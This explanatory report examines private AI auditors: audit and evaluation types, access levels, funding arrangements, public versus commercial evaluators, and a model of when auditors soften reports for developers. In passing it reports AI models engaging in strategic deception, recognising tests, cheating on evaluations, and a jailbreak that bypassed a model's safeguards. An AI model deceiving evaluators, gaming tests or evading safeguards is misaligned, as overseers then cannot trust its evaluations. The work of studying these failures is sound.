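# Private auditors of AI systems: the benefits of competition and the risk of collusion with developers

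## Who audits AI systems, and what is a private auditor?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that builds it (the developer), against stated criteria. It produces a conclusion that customers, insurers, regulators and other outsiders can rely on. AI audits are modeled on financial audits, in which an accounting firm examines a company's books so that shareholders don't have to take the directors' word for them. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces the field of AI auditing to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues.

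AI auditing drew little public attention until a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, promised to do more with outside evaluators. At the end of September, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Most candidates for that job are private auditors, meaning non-governmental organisations, whether for-profit or non-profit, that audit or evaluate AI systems.

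### Evaluation, audit and certification

Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that two people discussing an "AI audit" can have different ideas of whether it covers the training data as well as the finished model, and may disagree about whether it takes place before or after release. Some audits are statutory, meaning that a law requires them, as in New York City for AI systems that inform employment decisions. Others are voluntary, and the parties must settle the purpose, scope and timing themselves.

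An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. Some evaluations measure a capability, such as hacking, while others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned. The result alone does not settle whether the developer should release the model.

An audit adds criteria and a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Evaluations can supply part of the evidence. The auditor may also verify specific statements, such as how much computing power the developer says it used in training. For frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best), the paper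 reserves the word "audit" for rigorous outside checks that draw on deep access to non-public information. It surveyed practice up to December 2025 and concluded that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. Much of what outside bodies do for the leading developers is therefore evaluation, even when it is called an audit.

The criteria can be looser than a fixed set of rules. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a system with a standard or regulation, while in a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues doubted that compliance checks alone could give adequate assurance about large language models, because the standards had yet to emerge.

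Certification requires a certifier to attest that a product meets a predefined standard, and an institution to guard the integrity of the certificate. An audit can form the basis for certification, but the fact that a developer's model has been audited does not mean that it met any standard.

Auditors can also be internal or external. Internal auditors work for the developer and report to its board. They can see a great deal, but managers may ignore advice that threatens the business, and Mökander and colleagues note a higher risk of collusion between the auditors and the people they check. External auditors are independent third parties. They usually have less access, but their findings carry more weight. Mökander and colleagues conclude that language models require external audits. They first mention collusion as a weakness of internal audits, which external auditors are meant to remedy.

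Some external auditors work without the developer's help or privileged access, in what the literature calls adversarial audits. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial gender-classification systems were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved their products. In a collaborative audit, the developer gives the auditor access and works with them to find and reduce risks, so the auditor depends on the developer's goodwill. Mökander and colleagues favour collaboration because the developer has the resources and technical knowledge that an evaluation needs, but they concede that it is reasonable to question how independent such an audit is.

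### What auditors examine, and what they need to see

The same paper divides the work into three layers.

A governance audit examines the company's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management. For example, an auditor might check the records of a launch to see whether staff followed the company's own approval rules before releasing the model.

A model audit examines a model after its initial training and before its release. For example, an auditor can measure truthfulness by calculating a percentage score from the model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 domains including healthcare and politics. A high score does not guarantee that the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

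An application audit examines a product built on the model. For a recruitment tool, the auditor would ask whether its purpose is lawful, whether it stays within the developer's intended uses for the model, and how its results affect different groups of applicants. Assessing these effects requires testing before launch and monitoring afterward.

Audits at one layer inform audits at the others. For example, application auditors can use the limits found in a model audit to decide what to look for. One organisation does not have to cover all three layers, which require different expertise. Governance auditors need to know how companies run, model auditors need machine-learning skills, and application auditors need to know the field in which people will use the product.

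Each layer also requires a different degree of access. An application auditor can often work through the same programming interface (API) that customers use to send queries. A model auditor needs to manipulate the model's parameters and review how the developer trained it. A governance auditor needs the most access: to documents, premises, staff and training data, all under non-disclosure agreements.

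Writers on evaluation usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box access lets the evaluator query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. White-box access makes the internals fully available. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds a fourth level, "de facto white-box", where the evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

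These terms are used inconsistently. Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" for the governance auditor's access to the whole company, whereas in the evaluation papers it means access to the model. Papers also differ in how they classify access to a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sometimes includes it in black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box.

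An auditor's level of access limits what it can conclude. Nobody can try every input, so a black-box result depends heavily on how well the evaluator elicits the model's abilities. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can estimate the model's performance more directly than by sampling its answers. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary user. Where no law grants access, the developer decides how much to give.

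### Five ways to organise the work

Mökander and colleagues list five possible arrangements for who carries out the audits they propose, each with a counterpart in another field, but they leave the choice open.

| Who audits | Who pays | Counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A private service provider | The developer, which also chooses the auditor | Accounting firms in financial audits |
| A government agency | Government, industry or both | The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves food and drug substances |
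| An industry body | Member companies, through fees | The British Safety Council, in audits of workers' health and safety |
| A non-profit organisation | Public grants and voluntary donations | The Rainforest Alliance, in audits of forestry |
| An international organisation | Member countries | The International Atomic Energy Agency, in audits of nuclear medicine |

The first row is the client-pays model. The paper describes private providers as "under constant pressure to innovate", which helps because AI changes quickly. But their "reliance on good relationships with technology providers [developers] to remain in business" raises the risk of collusion. A government agency could make pre-release audits uniform and independent, but it might stifle innovation and take longer, and other countries might not accept its judgement.

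Both halves of the remark are plausible, but the paper offers little support for either. It cites nothing for the benefit of innovation, and its only citation for the risk of collusion is an experiment on pollution audits in India that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Applying findings about factories and their auditors to AI developers is an inference. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) repeats the five arrangements and the claim about private providers, but cites nothing for the claim. The chapter builds on the 2023 article, so its agreement adds no independent support. Both texts place the choice of auditor outside their scope and call for research on how well the different arrangements work.

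### What counts as collusion

Collusion, in the narrow sense, is a deal in which the auditor reports something it knows to be false in return for a fee, a new contract or some other favour from the developer.

Collusion in the broad sense does not require anyone to propose it. The auditor and the developer both know that a harsh report could lose the auditor a client, so the auditor writes a milder report than the evidence warrants. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gave usable help with a dangerous request in 4 attempts out of 100, and writes that the model "generally refuses" such requests. The statement is accurate but omits the number that a regulator would want. If the evaluator chose that wording to keep the developer's favour, this is collusion in the broad sense.

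Tacit leniency of this kind is the more realistic worry in AI. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that scrutiny can weaken without outright fraud if an assessor comes to rely on regular contracts from one company, holds shares in it, or later takes a job there.

It is also much harder to prove, because there is no agreement to find. This is one reason to distinguish collusion from dependence, which is the auditor's need for something the developer controls, such as fees, access, time, permission to publish or future work. A contract or funding statement will often reveal dependence. Proving collusion requires evidence that the auditor knew of more problems, or worse ones, than it reported, and held back to please the developer. A mild report is not enough, because an honest auditor may simply have missed the problems. Brundage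 and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They expect an honest auditor at the lowest level, who works for a few weeks and takes most of the company's statements at face value, to miss capabilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal.

### Who does the work now, and who pays

Audits are expensive. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money", the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the next level, which takes several months and relies mainly on direct evidence, costs $1 million or more.

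Commercial auditors usually charge the company they examine. The large professional services firms (PwC, Deloitte, KPMG and EY) offer AI audits to companies that want to reduce their risks. Anthropic picked Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will also pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff.

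CNBC reports that most of the specialist groups that evaluate frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are non-profits. Such organisations usually rely on grants and donations. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which non-profits would embed evaluators with their own funding. But Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding as well. The remark about collusion concerned private service providers that depend on developers' fees. A separate question, and probably the more important one for frontier models, is whether it also applies to a non-profit that takes no fee but cannot work without the developer's permission.

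Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release, at public expense. Developers have fixed safety problems found in these tests. The remaining two arrangements, audits by an industry association and by an international body, barely exist for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, has issued initial best practices but does not audit its members. Government institutes from several countries have run joint tests.

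In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems, an arrangement that fits none of the five rows. Neither relied on the other for fees, but each was assessing a direct competitor that was also assessing it.

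## What do private auditors do better than public bodies and non-profits?

Mökander and colleagues wrote that private providers are under constant pressure to innovate, but they did not explain how this would improve audits. The claim applies mainly to commercial auditors, because they compete for paying clients. Competition could draw in specialists, let capacity grow with demand and raise pay enough to attract scarce staff. It could also spread methods between developers and make automated testing tools worth building.

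Commercial evaluators have grown quickly. It is less clear that they invent better safety tests, because non-profits and public institutes built many of the best-known ones.

### How competition could improve audits

A company can enter a market as soon as it sees a need that existing auditors do not meet, without waiting for a legislature to widen an agency's remit. A small firm can win clients from larger ones by knowing a single field better. Coval, for example, tests AI voice agents that talk to a company's customers by phone. It simulates calls so that the company can find faults before its customers do. Investors led by Norwest put $28 million into the business (Dina, 2026, *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents*). Yupp, which lets users compare the answers of two or more models to the same question, entered the market a year earlier with $33 million (SiliconANGLE, 2025,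 *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform*).

Specialists are useful because no single organisation understands every field in which a model could do harm. NPR reports that outside evaluators with knowledge of a field can think of new ways to probe a model and assess its risks more precisely. But specialists do not have to be commercial, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, is a non-profit. There are a few dozen outside evaluation organisations worldwide, so there may be little competition within any one specialism.

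Commercial auditors can also expand without government funding. An auditor that charges for each job earns more when demand rises, and it can spend the extra income on staff. Investors may pay for the staff before demand rises if they expect it to.

Vals AI is the best-documented example. This for-profit company builds benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that measure how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, according to CNBC. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), announced a $40 million funding round that valued the company at $400 million, and wrote that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and the number of customers had doubled. These are the company's own figures, and Krishnan did not give revenue in dollars, so it may have grown from a small base.

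Donors can respond quickly too. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The new commitments exceed what Vals raised, although pledges to a charity and a sale of shares are not quite comparable. However, donors fund the work they care about, whereas a company can sell any test that someone will pay for.

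The argument about pay is plausible but has less evidence behind it. People who can audit a frontier model could often work for a developer instead. A commercial auditor can set its own salaries and offer shares, while a public agency may have to follow a civil-service pay scale. But the reports of Vals's growth don't cover what it pays or where its new staff came from. Some experts also evidently consider more than salary when choosing a job. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports more than 100 technical staff with experience at leading companies, universities and non-profits, over three times Vals's whole workforce. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), describes them as people who "answered the call" to help society manage AI safely.

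Higher pay also cannot quickly produce experts without industry ties. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with developers during their careers.

An auditor with several clients can apply what it learns from one to the next. If it finds that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it can look for the same behaviour in a rival's model. *A Science of Scheming*, for example, lists Apollo Research's work on 16 releases between August 2024 and July 2026: twelve from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Most of the work concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend.

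Apollo had examined models from several companies, so it could make comparisons that a developer testing only its own models could not. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. A year later it found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed.

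However, most groups like Apollo are non-profits. An evaluator needs access to several developers' models to make such comparisons, but it does not need a profit motive. Competition may even discourage sharing, because a firm that sells a method has a reason to keep it from rivals. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that private organisations that learn a great deal through inside access may not share it. It cites oil companies' research on climate change and the information that financial auditors withheld in the Enron scandal.

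Automated tools are expensive to build but cheap to reuse, so a commercial auditor can spread the cost over many clients, and its investors can pay for the work in advance. Vals AI built a system called Valkyrie to run benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *About Vals* states that the company has released the infrastructure as open-source software. A newer product, Vals Smith, lets anyone create a coding benchmark from a repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. Automating a test makes it cheaper and easier to repeat, but doesn't make it a better measure of risk.

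### Which audits suit commercial auditors

Stein and colleagues (2024) provide the most systematic comparison of public and private auditors for AI. They distinguish four types of auditor and rate each on independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. The table simplifies their reasoning.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Faces public scrutiny | Inflexible | Builds expertise if the public cares about the issue | Has legal mandates and security clearances |
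| External auditor that a public body appoints | Good work wins the next appointment | Slow tendering limits flexibility | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| External auditor that the developer selects | Lenient work wins the next appointment | Flexible market of firms | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Internal auditor | Serves private interests | Directly available | Knows the product | Has internal access |

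The two kinds of external auditor have the same expertise but differ in who hires them, which changes what they have to do to get more work. A government could therefore use commercial specialists without letting developers choose them, though it would lose some flexibility. Stein and colleagues stress that these are idealised types. In practice, many auditors appointed by public bodies have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting.

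To see which type suits which job, the researchers studied nine existing systems of audit:

- airworthiness certification of civil aircraft
- authorisation of radio-frequency devices
- approval of medical software
- audits of public companies' annual reports
- monitoring of the risks of financial securities
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity at government contractors
- cybersecurity in electricity grids
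- audits of large online platforms

Eight of the cases came from the United States, and the last came from the European Union.

They then estimated how critical each kind of audit was. An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, if a failure could badly hurt third parties, if claims are costly to verify, and if the auditor needs sensitive information. They used rough indicators for these factors. For example, they judged the cost of verification by how invasive the tests were, and how uncertain the risks were partly by the length of the relevant international standards.

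Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries where failures could cause serious harm and a few firms dominated. In aviation, they are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies check the auditors. There are too many devices for officials to inspect each one, and a faulty device usually does less damage than a faulty aircraft.

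Following this reasoning, Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or specialists those bodies appoint, to run tests of critical AI risks that require sensitive information and grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and black-box benchmark tests.

The researchers conclude that the public share of the work would require hundreds of public employees in a country like the United States. Around 1,800 people work on audits in US aviation and 1,200 on audits of medical devices. Scaled to the US generative AI industry, worth an estimated $25 billion in 2024, the aviation figure becomes 600 to 900 people and the medical device figure 100 to 200. They call these figures initial, rough approximations, and the industry has grown a great deal since 2024.

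The paper is a useful guide to how governments divide the work, but it is weak evidence about which division works best. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective any audit system was. Instead, they assumed that a system works well when the auditor's characteristics match the industry's needs. If governments had divided the work badly in all nine cases, this method would have led Stein and colleagues to recommend the same bad division for AI.

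The framework also doesn't settle how much public involvement AI auditing needs. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high) that combines criticality, market concentration, public concern and the skills required, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 and accounting 1.43. The researchers placed advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86. At the lower end, private firms would do most of the auditing, while at the upper end AI would need even more public involvement than nuclear cybersecurity.

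Stein and colleagues say little about innovation and give no data of their own on it. They argue that when developing audits is technical and fits firms' commercial interests, firms share information and standardise faster, which increases innovation. Their examples are telecommunications and cybersecurity in electricity grids. That gain comes from shared information and standards rather than from auditors competing for clients. They do suggest that benchmark tests "could benefit from the competitive dynamics of a private auditing market", but benchmarks are among the more standardised forms of AI testing. They also write that model audits require niche expertise and new methods, and they assign the most demanding of these audits to public bodies because independence matters more there. Their case for private auditors is therefore mostly about efficiency, and it is strongest for work that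 needs the least invention.

### What public institutes have built

A government body can invent and run advanced tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute has shown. The institute has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its own test suites in chemistry and biology, cyber, and autonomy, some of which compare models with human experts. The report found that models completed their first expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, after managing only apprentice-level tasks in 2023.

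One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute used this test on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in spring 2026. Like Apollo, the institute applied the same method to competing developers' models, and it did so without competing for their business.

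The AI Security Institute also gives away much of what it builds. Its Inspect toolkit helps other evaluators run tests, and in June 2026 it released parts of its engineering playbook as open source. Unlike a company, a public institute can justify building a tool because others will use it, even if it doesn't expect to earn the money back.

Public researchers are also free to criticise fashionable methods that other evaluators sell or promote. In July 2025, researchers at the UK institute argued that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. They compared these mistakes with those of 1970s researchers who misread anecdotes about chimpanzees and sign language. Defenders replied that extreme scenarios show what a model can do under particular conditions, even if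 they do not show how it will normally behave. The dispute matters because a method is not necessarily sound just because several developers use it.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done similar work on a smaller scale. NIST, its parent standards agency, lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and an agreement to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. CAISI has also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

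A lack of money is one of CAISI's main limits. IFP, a US think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers this too little for its duties. Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who wants to establish CAISI in law, believes it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that it could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). A company with that much unmet demand could raise its prices or look for investors, while CAISI has to wait for Congress and the administration to increase its funding.

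Politicians can also interfere with a public body's leadership and publications. The Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then changed its mind while he was starting the job. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He called for publication to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). His letter does not prove that anyone gave such an order. A commercial auditor faces no equivalent risk from a minister, although its contract with the developer may restrict what it can publish.

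Even a well-funded institute can lack authority. In April 2026 the UK institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that let users get around the safeguards and reach the model's dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify this because it was unable to test the final configuration properly. OpenAI also had no obligation to follow the institute's advice, and a commercial auditor would have had no more power to make it do so.

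CAISI has struggled to influence its own government. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI played only a peripheral role in these decisions, although it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline.

### Who paid for the new methods

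METR's history suggests that some of the early work on dangerous capabilities did not need competition for clients. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. That year she founded what became METR within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, published in 2024, described METR as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. When the UK government began to test models, it also worked with METR. METR had about 20 employees at the time and no obvious rival for that work.

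Its independence from government may still have helped. By late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, non-profits had more resources for safety research than universities and could move faster. These advantages come from private organisation rather than competition for fees, so they are a reason to let private bodies audit AI but not necessarily to adopt the client-pays model.

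Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed LMArena's method, and venture capital later paid for its growth into a business. Users vote on which model gives the better answer, and developers use the results to compare their products. *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) called its evaluations the "de facto standard", though Midha was explaining why his own firm had invested.

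Vals is a clearer case of commercial invention. It works with institutions in each profession to choose representative tasks, and it has developed ways to score the results automatically. It also keeps its test questions private. When questions are public, a developer can train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score overstate the model's ability. Krishnan told Inc. Russia that he got the idea for the company when he saw academic methods fall behind as models grew more powerful. He says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals's results in the documents they publish with new models.

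Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can do useful work, and only some concern safety. In August 2026 Vals announced a cyber benchmark built with academics, early work on mental health, and an "RSI Index" made with the cloud company CoreWeave. The initials usually stand for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The case for commercial innovation in safety will be stronger if developers base release decisions on these tests.

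Governments and charities also fund research that no single client would pay for. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the institute announced a first group of 60 projects and total funding of £27 million, some of it from partner organisations. A commercial auditor would struggle to recover the cost of this research, because its competitors could use the published results for free.

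### Do clients pay for better tests?

Competition improves a product when buyers can judge its quality and suffer if they choose badly. Some buyers of AI tests are in that position. If Coval misses a fault in a voice agent, its client's customers will notice. A bank that picks a model based on Vals's scores will find out if the model cannot do the work.

Koivula and Tlaie recount how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of the German organisations that now inspect products ranging from vehicles to medical devices. An association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money when one explodes, so it has a strong reason to inspect carefully.

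AI developers have mixed incentives to buy a good test. They benefit if the auditor finds a flaw early enough to fix. Krishnan compares developers that pay Vals to students who pay to take the SAT, a US college admissions exam, and says the results help developers find weaknesses. But universities decide which exams they accept, while no law requires developers to use a particular evaluator.

Krishnan also writes that developers "lack a credible way to demonstrate continued model progress". A developer that buys an evaluation to demonstrate progress wants a test that customers trust and that its model does well on. It will gladly pay for a hard test of legal or financial skill, but it has less reason to pay for a long search for dangerous abilities, because strangers would bear much of the harm and a bad result could delay the launch.

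Developers also value speed. They often give outside evaluators only days to test a model before release, which favours firms with automated tools that can start immediately. Quicker testing can be an improvement if it leaves time for more tests, but it can also make the result less reliable. The UK institute showed that standard evaluations limit the computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. An evaluator that keeps the limit low to save money may miss abilities that a determined user could bring out.

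Clients may not be able to tell a good evaluation from a poor one. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the specific settings tested. If specialists struggle to judge an evaluation, buyers are likely to choose evaluators on price, speed and reputation. Competition among inspectors has lowered standards in some other industries, but there seems to be no published evidence on how AI developers choose between evaluators.

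No one has run a controlled comparison of commercial, non-profit and public AI auditors. A fair one would give a team of each kind the same model, access, computing power and deadline, then count the serious problems each found. The tests of GPT-5.5 were not such a comparison, because the UK institute found its jailbreak in an earlier configuration than the one OpenAI's other testers approved.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for its first embedded evaluations with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has its own focus, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer. Goodfire will use its own software to analyse models' internals and monitor training. This division of labour makes good use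 of specialists, but the results will not show which kind of organisation is the better auditor, because no two of them are doing the same job.

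## Why would an auditor go easy on the developer it depends on?

An auditor that competes for clients also has to keep them. If it reports a serious problem, the developer may hire someone else to test the next model. Playing the problem down will probably keep the client, but somebody may find out. The auditor has a financial reason to go easy when it expects to lose more by reporting the problem than by playing it down.

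### When softening a report pays

The comparison involves four quantities:

- q, the added chance that an adverse report loses the client, compared with a softened one
- V, the value to the auditor of the continuing relationship
- p, the chance that someone discovers the softening
- L, the auditor's loss if they do

On average, an adverse report costs the auditor qV and a softened report costs it pL. Softening therefore pays when

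qV > pL

Suppose an auditor earns a margin (fees minus costs) of $1 million a year from one developer. It values each year's margin at 80% of the previous year's, because later money is worth less and the developer may leave for unrelated reasons. The relationship is then worth $5 million ($1 million + $0.8 million + $0.64 million, and so on). An adverse report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points. If the auditor softens the report, outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering it, and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business and legal claims.

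Softening saves the auditor 0.5 × $5 million = $2.5 million and risks 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million, so the auditor gains $1.5 million on average. Softening stops being profitable once p exceeds 0.125, because 0.125 × $20 million is $2.5 million. It is also unprofitable if only two engagements remain. Those are worth $1.8 million, so honesty costs $0.9 million, slightly less than the $1 million at risk. With three engagements left, honesty costs $1.22 million (0.5 × $2.44 million), so softening is profitable.

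The auditor earns this year's fee whichever report it writes, so that fee does not appear in the inequality. The developer's power comes from the future work it can withhold. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, identified future fees as the source of the threat to an auditor's independence. An auditor that already knows a client's business can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it earns a profit on that client that it would lose if the client left. An AI evaluator that has spent months learning a developer's internal systems is in a similar position.

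A large qV is a sign that an auditor depends on the developer, but many auditors would still report honestly even if it lost them money, out of professional pride or because they care about the harm.

Comparing average losses may also understate the temptation, because it treats a small, likely loss as equal to a large, unlikely one if their averages match. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) points out that people tend to gamble on a bigger loss rather than accept a guaranteed one. An auditor who angers a client faces the consequences soon, while one who softens a report may face them years later or never.

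### How other clients can protect an auditor

DeAngelo also explained why some auditors would stay honest. If outsiders catch an auditor cheating for one client, it may also lose its other clients and the profits they bring. A large auditor has more of these profits to lose, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent.

The inequality simplifies if every client is worth V and discovery would drive away n other clients. L is then nV, and V cancels out, leaving q > pn. With the numbers above, softening loses money only if more than ten other clients would leave (0.5 ÷ 0.05). The $20 million loss in the example is equivalent to losing four.

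Large accounting firms have enough clients that they don't depend heavily on any one. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 US companies that the largest firms audited in 1996. No company made up as much as 0.2% of the combined sales of its auditor's clients.

However, a local office, rather than the firm as a whole, agrees the contract, runs the audit and issues the report. The average client made up around 8% of its office's total, and losing a big one could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the office's partners. Moore and colleagues add that a partner's career can depend on a single client, even when losing it would barely affect the firm. They say research is inconclusive on whether larger audit firms resist pressure better.

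### Why the terms are worse in AI

Only a few companies build frontier models. If there were five, each worth the same to an auditor, it could lose at most four others by cheating for one. In the simplified version, pn would be 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, far below the q of 0.5, so going easy on one developer would pay even if discovery ended the auditor's business with all the others. The auditor could add smaller clients, but it would need many to match one leading developer.

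In this respect, a frontier evaluator is more like a local accounting office than a global accounting firm. For example, most of the model releases Apollo Research has worked on came from OpenAI, though that is not evidence that Apollo was lenient.

V also includes access to unreleased models, which matters even to a non-profit that charges nothing. This part of V is harder for outsiders to measure because there is no invoice for access.

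The chance of discovery is probably low as well. An auditor suffers for softening a report only if the problem comes to light and outsiders conclude that the auditor knew about it. No event reliably exposes a bad AI audit in the way that a bankruptcy leads investigators to examine a company's accounts or an explosion shows that a boiler was faulty. Nobody may ever use the dangerous ability that the auditor left out of its report, or a criminal may use it without revealing which model helped. The developer may also replace the model within months.

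When a problem emerges, the auditor can say it missed the problem, and this may well be true. Koivula and Tlaie write that the field still needs standards for what counts as sufficient evidence. Without such standards, it is hard to show that an auditor did less than it should have.

Even in accounting, where standards are much more mature, regulators do not always pursue the auditor. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented company accounts, or 17%. If an AI model's hidden problem had a 30% chance of emerging, and outsiders then blamed the auditor 17% of the time, p would be about 5%. This is only an illustration, because Kedia and colleagues note that auditors are unlikely to have been complicit in every case, and an auditor can lose clients without being charged.

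DeAngelo's protection also relies on other clients leaving an auditor that goes easy on one of them, but some may prefer to stay. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe of the University of Arkansas found that US audit firms gained fewer clients when they reported more flaws in companies' internal controls, according to Quartz's *Accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable*. If AI developers behave the same way, an auditor that reports honestly on one of them could lose business from several, so its other clients would add to the temptation to go easy.

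Developers have a reason to avoid an auditor known to be lenient, because nobody would believe its reports. A developer with something to hide benefits most from an auditor that is lenient with it but that outsiders consider strict.

### Opinion shopping

A developer has leverage over its auditor because it can switch to another. Choosing or changing auditors to get a favourable report is called opinion shopping. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, warn that developers may select auditors who are especially favourable to them. This could lead to biased or incomplete evaluations and unwarranted public confidence in the model.

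Opinion shopping can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 30% chance of missing a certain problem, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one of them has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can try all three privately and publish only the result it likes best, its chance of getting at least one clean report rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

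When developers shop for auditors, they also reward lenient methods over time. Evaluators disagree in good faith about how long to search for a dangerous ability and how much weight to give an alarming result in an artificial scenario. If developers keep hiring the evaluators whose methods produce fewer alarming results, those evaluators grow and train the next generation of staff, and the average audit becomes more lenient even though no evaluator has changed their mind.

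A developer that hires evaluators separately for each release can drop one without dismissing it, by not hiring it for the next one. Outsiders might never learn why, since the developer can give ordinary reasons such as cost, scheduling or a change of focus.

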